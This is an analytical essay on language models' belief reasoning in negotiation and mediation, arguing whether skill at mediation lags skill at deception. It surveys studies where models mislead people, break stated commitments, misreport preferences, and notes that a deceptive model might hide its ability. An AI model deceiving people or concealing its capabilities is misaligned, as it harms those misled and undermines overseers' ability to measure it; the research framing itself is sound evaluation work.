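First-order attribution is easy for current systems. GPT-6 Sol managed it without being prompted to reason, and the four models averaged 90% with such prompting. Current systems can also attribute second- and third-order beliefs, but not reliably. The models averaged only 62% and 50%, respectively, even when they reasoned step by step.

Models rarely manage fourth- and fifth-order reasoning when they answer quickly, but they do better with more computation. With extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before answering, the four models averaged about 60% at both orders. Adding the external record raised the averages to 83.2% at the fourth order and 85.8% at the fifth.

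Ann's lie about the bicycle frame requires only levels of belief that are easy to track. As worded, her lie about her limit and Carol's prediction that Ann will hold out for more if she hears a price of 80 are both second-order, where models are much less reliable. But You and colleagues designed their questions to require tracking every level, which ordinary bargaining seldom does. A model that treats Ann's limit as a number attached to the bicycle, or has learned how sellers react to a proposal, could lie or mediate well without tracking the second level.

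## How well do language models find agreements, and what limits them?

Language models that negotiate with each other nearly always reach agreement. The quality of their agreements varies much more, depending on how much the two sides need to learn about each other.

### Five issues at once

When Ann and Bob settle only the price of the bicycle, any price from 60 to 100 gives the same total gain. Suppose they also have to agree on a day, on whether Ann includes her lock, and on how Bob will pay. Both may want to meet on Saturday. Bob may badly want the lock, which is no use to Ann, while she cares more about getting cash. They can now both accept a deal that loses much of the possible gain, for example if they meet on Tuesday because each assumed the other preferred it.

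*Mind or Message?*, an audit from September 2026, tested language models on negotiations like this. Each of its 40 scenarios had five issues with five possible settlements each, and each side had a private table giving the points each settlement was worth. Two issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so the sides could trade concessions. On a third they wanted opposite things, on a fourth they wanted the same thing, and the fifth hardly mattered to either. Since there were only $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible deals, the researchers could score them all. Models from two families negotiated each scenario four times, swapping sides, and in half of the negotiations they were allowed to misrepresent their priorities.

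The models nearly always reached a deal, but only one of their 154 deals was Pareto optimal. On average, a deal wasted 20.5% of the available joint value. In 76.6% of deals, the models missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides had the same preference. Choosing at random among the deals acceptable to both sides wastes 24.1% of the value and misses that outcome 75.2% of the time. The models therefore wasted slightly less value than random choice, but did no better than chance at finding the outcome both sides preferred.

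An agreement fails Pareto optimality if even one small improvement was left unmade, so the 20.5% loss is a fairer measure of how the models did. The loss was 21.6% when the models were allowed to mislead and 19.5% when they were told to be honest, so lying explains little of it.

### What they got wrong about each other

The researchers then put a model in each negotiator's place, showed it the finished transcript and asked what the other side wanted. It named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. It recognised the shared interest 36.9% of the time. Its estimates of the partner's reservation value were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100.

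Those estimates were nearly always too high. When the researchers described the partner as senior rather than junior, the average estimate rose by 1.10 points and the average error rose by 1.09, which happens only if almost every estimate was already above the true value. The researchers had set each side's limit at 30% of its maximum possible score, so a negotiator who assumed its partner's limit matched its own would have been about right. The model instead judged partners to be much harder to satisfy than they were.

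When the model guessed its partner's priorities, by contrast, it relied too much on its own. To test this, the researchers gave the same transcripts to a reader that hadn't taken part but had a private stake in similar deals. The reader's table of points matched the partner's priorities in one version and was the inverse in the other. The partner's words and offers didn't change, so a reader relying on that evidence would have given the same answer both times. The reader named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% with the inverse one. Rewriting the partner's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 percentage points.

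This is a simpler mistake than losing track of nested beliefs. When asked what someone else wanted, the reader partly answered with its own preferences, which is a zero-order answer to a first-order question. Doing so may be sensible among people with similar tastes, but the two sides in these scenarios always had different top priorities.

### Was the second order easier than the first?

The researchers also asked the model a second-order question, which was what the partner believed the negotiator's top priority to be. The model's answers matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was right only 51.2% of the time. At first sight, the model seems better at second-order than first-order reasoning.

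But the second-order question is often easy, because negotiators know their own priorities. If the partner has guessed correctly, a negotiator can answer correctly by naming its own top priority, without reasoning about the partner's beliefs. The model named the negotiator's true priority 68.8% of the time.

These three figures are enough to separate the easy cases from the hard ones. Let $x$ be the percentage of cases in which the answer, the partner's belief and the true priority were all the same. It can't be more than 51.2. All the other matches, and all the other answers that named the true priority, must fall within the 48.8% of cases where the partner was wrong. No answer can do both in those cases, so

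$$(72.5 - x) + (68.8 - x) \leq 48.8, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x \geq 46.25.$$

The model matched the partner's belief at least 90% of the time when that belief was right, but only 44% to 54% of the time when it was wrong. Only the cases where the belief was wrong require keeping the two levels apart. In those cases, the model did better than guessing and about as well as it did on the first-order question.

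Even this result may overstate the model's ability. A single model answered all the questions, so it was in effect predicting its own answers in the other role after reading the same transcript. If a remark misled it in one role, it could easily predict that the same remark would mislead the partner. The researchers also attribute both kinds of answer to the shared record of the conversation rather than to separate models of two minds.

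The model seems to have lost little accuracy at the extra level, but about half of its first-order guesses were wrong, so first-order accuracy is the more likely constraint. If Bob wants a discount, Carol gains little by working out that Ann thinks he wants the lock, unless she also knows that Ann is mistaken.

The audit offers only weak evidence that better guesses lead to better deals, though. In the half of the negotiations with more accurate guesses, the models wasted 20.0% of the value, compared with 21.3% in the other half. They captured the shared interest in 26.7% of deals, compared with 18.8%. The researchers measured the guesses after the negotiations, and the guesses may not reflect what guided the models' offers.

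### One price, or one secret

Models do much better when less of the deal depends on what the other side keeps private. Bergemann and colleagues had five models, all now old, haggle over the prices of 600 products. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Each side had a private price limit. When these limits left a zone of agreement, the models made a deal 86% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and its role.

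These rates don't contradict the theorem that some worthwhile sales must fail, because the theorem assumes that each side does as well as it can for itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, conceded quickly as a buyer and kept only 24.3% of the gain when it made a deal, yet it had the lowest success rate of any buyer.

A third of the products had no zone of agreement, and the models almost never traded them. Sellers accepted less than their limit in 1.1% of these negotiations, averaged across the reported rates, and each model paid more than its limit as a buyer in at most 0.4%. Nearly all of the sellers' mistakes came when OpenAI's o3 was the buyer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sold below their limits only to o3, 11.5% and 9.5% of the time respectively.

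Avoiding a bad deal doesn't require belief reasoning, because each side only has to keep to its own limit. The prompts also told the models to check every offer against that limit before responding. The low rate of bad deals is therefore good evidence that the models can keep to a limit under pressure, but it is no evidence that they worked out that no deal was acceptable to both sides.

The most successful model, o3, opened at about three times its limit when selling, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then made the largest concessions. It got 77% of the gain as a seller and still closed more deals than any other model. It may have estimated accurately what each buyer would pay, but a seller who always starts very high and comes down fast could get similar results without thinking about the buyer.

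*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026), a supply-chain study, compared models with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates them correctly after every offer. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a total payment. The buyer privately knew whether average demand was 80 or 40 units, and the seller thought the two equally likely. In the main set of negotiations, nine models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and earned 95.4% of the maximum joint profit.

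This problem is easier than the one with five issues because only one side has a secret, and that secret has only two possible values. The buyer can find the best quantity without knowing anything about the seller. Each unit sells for 60 and costs 30 to make, so the quantity that maximises joint profit is the buyer's average demand, and only the payment is left to negotiate.

The models negotiated for 2.98 rounds on average, while the theory predicts 1.25. If each round of delay reduces a deal's value by the amounts given in the prompts, they kept 66.2% of the possible profit, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. The strongest models took the most rounds but found the best contracts. The weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did. A model can avoid such contracts by calculating its own profit, so these failures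 are better evidence of poor arithmetic than of poor theory of mind.

### Telling models to think about each other

If poor first-order guesses are the problem, a prompt to think harder about the other side might help. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested this in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, using a game where two models draw on a shared pool of resources. Each model has private projects that need particular mixes of resources. Each sends up to five messages, then they decide separately what to buy. If their combined requests for any resource exceed what the pool contains, neither scores. They play four rounds. The researchers used only scenarios in which every model, working alone with full information, could find the best joint plan.

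Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash found the best joint plan in 20.7% of rounds. That figure fell to 16.3% when the prompt told them to think about which projects the other was pursuing and how their interests aligned or clashed. It rose to 28.8% when the prompt instead told them to begin by sharing the details of their projects.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the first prompt distracted the models from carrying out their own plans. But the test had only 20 games of four rounds, and the drop from about 17 successes to about 13 could be chance. The safer conclusion is that the first prompt had no visible benefit, while asking for the facts probably helped. The result also doesn't show that reasoning about others is useless, since the models may have had too little information to reason from.

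A larger test, with 120 games, removed the guesswork by showing Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each other's projects from the start:

| | Projects private | Projects visible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they asked for too much | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best joint score | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Workable but poor plans repeated in the next round | 23.1% | 46.7% |
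| Rounds with conflicting ideas of the situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds in which a model broke a stated commitment | 14.8% | 13.8% |

(Another language model judged the last two rows.) Knowing each other's projects nearly eliminated misunderstandings and raised the average score, but the models did not find the best plan more often. They settled on an early plan and kept to it even when a better one was available. They also broke commitments about as often as before. So a lack of first-order knowledge explained only some of their failures in this game.

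### When knowing more makes things worse

Accurate first-order knowledge can reduce joint gains, because negotiators also use it to get a larger share. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had each of ten recent models negotiate with copies of itself, and varied how much the copies knew about each other. In one game, two copies could trade units of two resources. GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the greatest possible joint gain when it knew only the other's order of preference, but 90.8% when it knew exactly how much the other valued each resource.

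Exact values let a model work out how little it could offer. In the markets where the second player had more room to make low offers, giving GPT-6 Sol exact values raised that player's gain by 11.1 percentage points and lowered the first player's by 22.5. With Claude Sonnet 5, by contrast, joint gains rose from 72.1% to 85.6% because the extra detail helped it find better trades.

The losses were greater in a double auction with three buyers and three sellers, who each named a price once without talking. When the models had only the ranking of the limits, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4%. When they had everyone's exact limits, these figures fell to 64.1% and 62.1%. With the exact limits, every model set prices further above its cost as a seller, and nearly every model bid further below its value as a buyer.

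When Ann and Bob negotiate alone, knowing each other's limits can keep them from trading. Ann may ask for 95 because she knows that Bob would pay 100, while Bob may offer 65 because he knows that Ann would take 60. They then miss a sale that both know is worthwhile. Ann could try to avoid this through second-order reasoning, by considering that Bob knows her limit, but that won't tell her what to ask. If both expect to trade at 70, neither gains by naming another price, and the same is true at 90. They need a shared expectation about the price. Further reasoning about each other's beliefs doesn't supply one, but Carol could create one just by suggesting 80.

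Good trades are harder to find with ten resources than with two. With ten, exact values raised the joint gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1 went from 63.8% to 80.4%. Lack of first-order knowledge therefore seems to be the main constraint when a good deal is hard to find, while competition over shares matters more when one is easy to find. A mediator who doesn't want a share should be able to use this knowledge without that competition getting in the way.

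### When a model is the mediator

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues published in 2024, was an early system for finding common ground. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes how it drafts statements for people discussing a social or political question, then ranks the drafts by predicting which ones each person would prefer. Those predictions are first-order, no matter how many people take part.

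Researchers have since built broader tests of AI mediators. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) lets a model decide when and how to intervene in simulated negotiations among several parties, and measures how the level of consensus changes. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) varies the disputants' emotional reactions, cultural identity and bargaining posture, among other things.

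*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, September 2026) reports an experiment with 164 people. Each person played an online seller, and a language model played an angry buyer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two had to settle a refund, two negative reviews and possible apologies. One group had GPT-5 as the mediator, with a smaller model deciding when it should speak. Another group's mediator was a person recruited online with no mediation training, and a third group had no mediator.

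The talks ended without a deal in 47.3% of disputes with the AI mediator, 58.0% with a human mediator and 54.2% with none. With about 55 disputes in each group, these differences could easily be chance. The evidence that the AI mediator calmed people down was clearer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the negative emotion in sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 afterwards, while the human mediators produced no significant change. Another language model rated these emotions, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's ratings for anger and hardly at all for fear and sadness.

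The AI mediator may also have helped people find better deals. When the two sides cared about different issues, and so had more to gain from trading concessions, sellers scored higher with the AI than with a human mediator. The two sides' combined score showed the same pattern but narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.056$). The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

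Both kinds of mediator could see how many points each side had assigned to each issue, so they didn't face the inference problem that makes Carol's job hard. A mediator who can see that the buyer cares most about the refund and the seller cares most about the bad review can propose exchanging one for the other without guessing what either side wants or what they think of each other. The human mediators mostly didn't suggest such exchanges, even though they had this information and could earn a larger bonus for a better joint deal.

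Bergen and Kraus tested the step that Hale and Gratch left out. Students preparing for a dispute with two imaginary roommates talked privately for eight to ten minutes with either a professional mediator or a program built on GPT-4o. The mediator or program then inferred the student's preferences. The program's typical error was 0.61, 36% lower than the professionals' 0.95. This is some evidence that even an old model can do a mediator's first-order work well, though only 20 students talked to the program and 18 to the professionals. The program also had a separate part that only predicted preferences, while the professionals had to run the conversation too.

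The students had no reason to mislead either kind of mediator, because they weren't hiding a limit that could cost them money if revealed, and no negotiation followed. The program expressed approval in 36.6% of its messages, about twice as often as the professionals. Its students came away rating the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while students who had talked to a professional rated them as less important, which should make compromise easier. Changes to the prompts later cut the program's rate of approval to 16.8%.

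Erdogan and colleagues come closest to testing a mediator when values are hidden. In 30 of their two-resource markets, they added a third copy of the same model, told it to maximise the total gain, and had it propose a trade that the other two could privately accept or reject. They tried this with four models. When the mediator knew both sides' exact values, the results were close to the best possible, and exact values no longer had the drawback they had in direct talks. When it knew only their orders of preference, or less, the negotiators did better without a mediator.

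In these markets, a mediator that knew which resource each side preferred should have been able to propose the best trade without knowing how strong the preferences were. Each side held several units of one resource and preferred the other, so swapping all of those units one for one would have benefited both sides and maximized their total gain. The mediator's difficulty in that condition was therefore at least partly a failure to work out what followed from the facts it had.

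The mediator was also at a disadvantage because it had to make its proposal without asking questions, while two models negotiating directly had up to eight messages to learn what the other wanted. A mediator that could question both sides in private might do nearly as well as one that knew their values from the start, if they told it the truth.

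## Would skill at mediation appear later than skill at deception?

Language models could mislead an unsuspecting burglar in 2023, but in 2026 they still mediated poorly when they weren't told exactly what each side wanted. These results are weak evidence for the hypothesis, even though they came in the order it predicts, because they compare an easy lie with a hard mediation. Models would probably have managed the easy task first however many levels of belief reasoning each one needs.

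### Which premises does the argument need?

The argument that mediation is a lagging indicator of deception has three premises:

1. Mediation needs more levels of attribution than deception.
2. AI systems acquire higher levels later than lower ones.
3. Depth of belief reasoning is what holds mediation back.

Good mediation would then appear after good deception.

To check whether this follows, let $d$ be the date when models can handle as many levels of belief reasoning as deception needs, and $m$ the corresponding date for mediation. Each skill also has other requirements, such as fluent conversation, which models meet at date $x_D$ for deception and $x_M$ for mediation. A skill appears once models meet all its requirements, so deception appears at $\max(d, x_D)$ and mediation at $\max(m, x_M)$.

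If mediation needs more levels and levels arrive in order, $m$ is later than $d$. The argument doesn't need the premise that depth holds mediation back, because if something else takes longer than depth, mediation arrives even later. But it leaves out a premise it needs, that $x_D$ comes before mediation does. Suppose models could handle deception's levels in 2023 and mediation's in 2025, but couldn't keep a long false story straight until 2027. If models had everything else mediation needs by 2025, mediation would come first even though all three stated premises were true.

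Skill at mediation could appear later than skill at deception even if both require only one level of belief reasoning, because mediation's other requirements could take longer to meet. A lag therefore wouldn't confirm that mediation requires more levels.

The first premise must also hold strictly, meaning that nobody can mediate well with fewer levels. If a posted price or a learned routine can replace the extra level, mediation can appear before $m$.

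The evidence that higher levels appear later is mixed. Even the models of September 2026 are much less accurate at the second order than at the first when a question forces them to track both levels. But in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT predicted where someone would look 83.33% of the time in the first-order version of the box task and 93.75% in the second-order version, although the second-order questions supplied much of the reasoning. Several earlier models did little better than guessing across the tasks, so the two orders seem to have appeared in the same generation of models. An external record also made deep questions much easier without changing the model. The gap between $d$ and $m$ may therefore be shorter than the gap between one model and the next.

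### What an observer could conclude

If skill at mediation always appears later than skill at deception, any AI that mediates well can also deceive. This could be useful because deceptive skill is hard to measure directly. A good deceiver might hide its ability, but it has less reason to hide its skill at mediation. A model may also be able to deceive even if it seldom does. In a version of the 2023 tests that gave GPT-4 no reason to mislead anyone, it named the wrong room 0.42% of the time. This rose to 59.58% after a prompt that had it first describe how to outmanoeuvre rivals by unethical means.

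If skill at mediation appears later than skill at deception, a model that mediates badly may already deceive well. Bad mediation therefore wouldn't rule out skill at deception, and waiting for models to mediate well would be a poor way to get a warning.

If skill at mediation appears first, a system's ability to mediate doesn't show whether it can deceive. But there may then be a period when AI can help people reach agreements and can't yet fool them. In *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues more broadly that the order in which AI changes the world matters because early changes affect how well people can handle later ones. It tentatively expects AI to change how people understand the world and make decisions before anything like agentic superintelligence exists.

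That danger goes well beyond the ability to tell a lie, though. Models have been able to fool trusting listeners since at least 2023, so any such period could only come before they can deceive people who are suspicious and check what they hear.

Forethought also points out that people can change the order by investing in one technology rather than another. This weakens the indicator, because if companies train a model specifically to mediate, it may become good at mediation without the deceptive skill that used to come first.

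### Why mediation might lag anyway

A lie works if one person believes it, while a deal needs two people to agree. Suppose Carol, our mediator, can win over any one person 70% of the time. A lie to Bob then succeeds 70% of the time, but if she needs both Ann and Bob to accept a price, and they decide independently, she succeeds 49% of the time. A deceiver can also try many targets, so a fraudulent message may be worth sending even if it fools only one reader in a hundred. A mediator who settled one dispute in a hundred would get little work.

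This advantage shrinks when the liar faces repeated questions. A liar who has a 90% chance of getting through each question undetected will get through ten only 35% of the time.

Agreement on the main issue may not be enough for a deal. In one of the disputes that Hale and Gratch collected, a human mediator asked whether the seller would refund the basketball jersey if the buyer returned it. The seller said yes, and the buyer offered to return it. But they reached no deal because the buyer refused to apologise and the seller lost patience. People's priorities can also change during a dispute. Participants ranked the issues by importance before and after, and the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.58, so even a mediator who knew their priorities exactly at the start might be wrong about them by the end.

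Mediation also requires trust. Ann won't tell Carol that she'd take 60 unless she is confident that Carol won't tell Bob. A liar needs trust too, but perhaps only for a few minutes. With an AI mediator, Ann may also worry that Bob could trick the system into revealing her limit, or that the company running it favours him. She might take that risk over a bicycle, but a government negotiating a border probably wouldn't.

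The parties must also keep the deal, so someone may have to check that they do. Broken deals could be a serious problem if AI systems bargain on people's behalf. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models played games in which they publicly announced what they would do and then chose an action. The paper analyses 20,428 cases in which a model did not do what it had announced.

People's time can also be a constraint. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine the opinions of thousands of people, but those people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. A faster mediator doesn't reduce this work.

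Distrust, weak enforcement and limited attention delay the use of AI mediators more than they delay the development of mediation skill. Mediation will therefore seem to lag further behind deception if we judge by when AI mediators become common than if we test what models can do.

### Why mediation might come first

Simple procedures can settle some disputes without any belief reasoning. A posted price is one example, and it works just as well when Ann and Bob know how it works. Fraudsters have scripts too, but a scam stops working once everybody knows the script.

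A mediator can also ask the people involved for help, while someone who wants to deceive Bob can't ask him which lies he would believe. If Carol is mediating and wants to know whether Bob cares more about the price or the lock, she can ask him, and he often has a reason to tell her the truth.

Companies also have reasons to develop models' skill at mediation. They can sell it and measure progress by whether people agree and are satisfied. They train models not to lie, but there is also demand for models that can persuade people to buy things, and persuasion has a lot in common with deception. Training against lying may also make a model lie less often without making it worse at lying, as GPT-4's response to the unethical prompt suggests.

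Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes what such products might look like. AI delegates could find complicated bargains in minutes by negotiating through a neutral system that has access to both sides' confidential information. Other tools would settle disputes cheaply, or check, without exposing people's private data, that they were keeping an agreement. Forethought thinks a world with much better tools for reasoning and coordination is achievable soon.

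Current models can already interview a group and draft a summary of what its members agree on. But high-stakes bargaining needs much better protection against leaks and manipulation, and a system that checks compliance has to handle forged evidence. AI may therefore be able to settle minor workplace disputes well before governments would trust it with a treaty.

### Will people tell an AI mediator the truth?

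A neutral system that uses confidential information to find deals depends on people reporting that information accurately. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that people will sometimes gain by misreporting their limits, unless the system gives up some deals that would have benefited both sides.

The designer could accept that loss, since rules that tolerate lying can't do better in equilibrium. But real people don't calculate equilibria. If they can't work out which lie is most profitable, perhaps they won't bother to lie, and the mediator could recover some of the lost deals. The evidence isn't encouraging. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models on rules for matching participants with partners. One was the Boston mechanism, which cities have used to assign pupils to schools. Under this rule, a pupil who ranks a popular school first and doesn't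 get in may find the second choice already full, so the pupil may do better by ranking a safer school first. The models seemed to understand this, and some of those that misreported often got a match they liked at least as much. A more complicated rule called EADA didn't stop the models from misreporting, but those that did often ended up worse off.

People also lie when they have nothing to gain, as many weak participants did to the computer mediator in the laboratory conflict.

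A more promising approach is to link each deal to future deals or other issues. If Ann expects to use the same mediator next year, a reputation for honesty may be worth more to her than a better price for one bicycle. Bargaining over several issues at once may also help. The theorem's logic still applies to the larger game, but the parties may lose a smaller share of the gains.

Another problem is that people who can lie might take advantage of AI delegates that can't. But a truthful delegate could still decline to reveal Ann's limit, and over thousands of deals it could build a reputation that no single seller could match.

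All this makes it harder to tell when skill at mediation has appeared. If Ann and Bob bargain strategically, even a perfect mediator can't close every worthwhile deal, while a deceiver facing a trusting listener has no such limit. If we compared raw success rates, skill at mediation could seem to appear later just because of the theorem.

### When did models first match people?

The clearest early result for mediation comes from the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published on 18 October 2024, reports that its 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements of common ground to those written by human mediators. They did so in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The margin is small, but the machine already matched people at this task.

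The best comparison for deception comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). People took a two-choice quiz while chatting with a persuader, which was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success. When the persuader was assigned to mislead them, they chose the wrong answer 45.67% of the time with Claude and 35.36% with a person. Some would have answered wrongly anyway, so the gap of about ten percentage points is more informative than either figure.

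The version of Claude in that experiment dates from 22 October 2024, four days after the Habermas Machine's results were published. These dates suggest that the two skills appeared at about the same time, though mediation would be slightly ahead because the Habermas Machine experiments must have taken place before publication.

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) provides some evidence that skill at deception appeared earlier. In the study, GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, played 35 games of Mafia, in which two secret villains try to avoid detection. Another model read the transcripts up to the end of each day and tried to name the villains. It found at least one of them in 52.27% of its attempts, compared with 58.62% for games between people. However, random guessing would have succeeded less often in the GPT-4o games, which accounts for 2.5 points of the 6.4-point difference.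 GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's only six, so the detector was judging very different kinds of conversation. On the fourth day, the detector did better against GPT-4o than against people, though only nine games with GPT-4o and eight between people lasted that long.

These tests aren't comparable enough to establish an order, because they involve an easy form of mediation and a moderately difficult form of deception. The Habermas Machine's participants gave their opinions freely and had no limits to hide. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that common ground here means statements people accept for the sake of the conversation, even if they don't hold them as deep beliefs. Ann can accept such a statement without giving up any money. The quiz takers, by contrast, knew that the advice "may or may not be helpful", so they had reason to be wary.

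Claude's success may not have depended on reasoning about beliefs, either. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude may have persuaded people by expressing more conviction. Its influence faded over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

Models look much less advanced at harder mediation. Yun and colleagues tested eight models on simulated disputes in which the mediator wasn't told what either side wanted and had to infer it from the conversation. Even the best model closed only about a third of the gap between the consensus reached without a mediator and full agreement. Compared with the quiz results, this suggests a lag of well over a year. But no human mediators took the same test, and the researchers chose disputes that had failed all three times without a mediator, so professionals might not have done much better.

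### A test with matched tasks

A better test would use the same scenarios for both skills. Bergemann and colleagues have built a simulated market with private price limits that could supply these scenarios. The model being tested would always play Carol, who talks privately with Ann and Bob. In one version she would help them agree, and in the other she would mislead one of them. She would have the same information and could send the same number of messages in both. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of direct talks with mediation changed the objective, the prompt and the way of communicating at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one change.

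The scenarios would come in two depths. In the shallower one, the bicycle's frame is sound, but Bob thinks it is cracked because it creaks, so he offers only 50. In the deeper one, Ann would take 60 but is holding out for 90 because Bob told her last month that he would pay 100. She doesn't know that he has since lost his job and can't go above 70.

| | As mediator, Carol must | As deceiver, Carol must |
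|---|---|---|
| First-order scenario | see that Bob offers 50 because he thinks the frame is cracked | get Ann to think the frame is cracked, so that she accepts 50 |
| Second-order scenario | see that Ann holds out because she thinks Bob would pay 100 | get Bob to think Ann won't take less than 70 |

The two tasks in each row have the same order of attribution. Treating the limits as numbers attached to the bicycle doesn't change this, because it removes one level from both tasks in the second row.

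Carol might succeed through habit, for example by always pressing the seller to come down. Each scenario therefore needs a second version in which the relevant belief is different. In one, Bob still has his job and Ann is right about what he would pay. In another, Ann has already told Bob her real limit, so the lie about 70 will probably fail. A model that tracks beliefs should behave differently in the two versions of a scenario, while one that relies on habit won't.

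Yun and colleagues' scoring method could be adapted for both tasks. They run each dispute with and without the mediator and calculate how much of the possible improvement the mediator achieves:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{S_{\text{with}} - S_{\text{without}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{without}}}.$$

In their test, $S$ measures consensus and $S_{\text{best}}$ is 1, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 counts as a gain of one third. For the matched test, $S$ would be the gain from trade when Carol mediates and the strength of the target's false belief when she deceives. If Ann and Bob can misreport their limits, $S_{\text{best}}$ for mediation should be the highest gain that the theorem allows. The researchers should also do new runs without Carol. If they reuse the failed runs that led them to choose a dispute, a mediator may get credit for deals that would have happened by luck on another attempt.

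The same programs should play Ann and Bob throughout, since better opponents could hide a model's progress. Researchers should count refusals separately. In 2023, ChatGPT tended to refuse the burglar question because it treated the question as a request for help with something illegal, which had nothing to do with whether it could deceive. Researchers could run the test on each new model and on older ones that are still available.

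If the timing depends on the order of belief attribution, models should become good at both first-order tasks at about the same time, and at both second-order tasks later. If mediation appears later than deception at both orders, something else is delaying it. The difficulty may come from having to satisfy two people, which could be tested with a version in which Ann has already agreed to any price above 60 and only Bob's consent is in doubt.

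The date each skill appears would still depend on what counts as good. Professional mediators and experienced salespeople would be natural standards for comparison, but if people are much better at mediating than at lying, models will overtake them at lying first, even if they improve at both equally fast.
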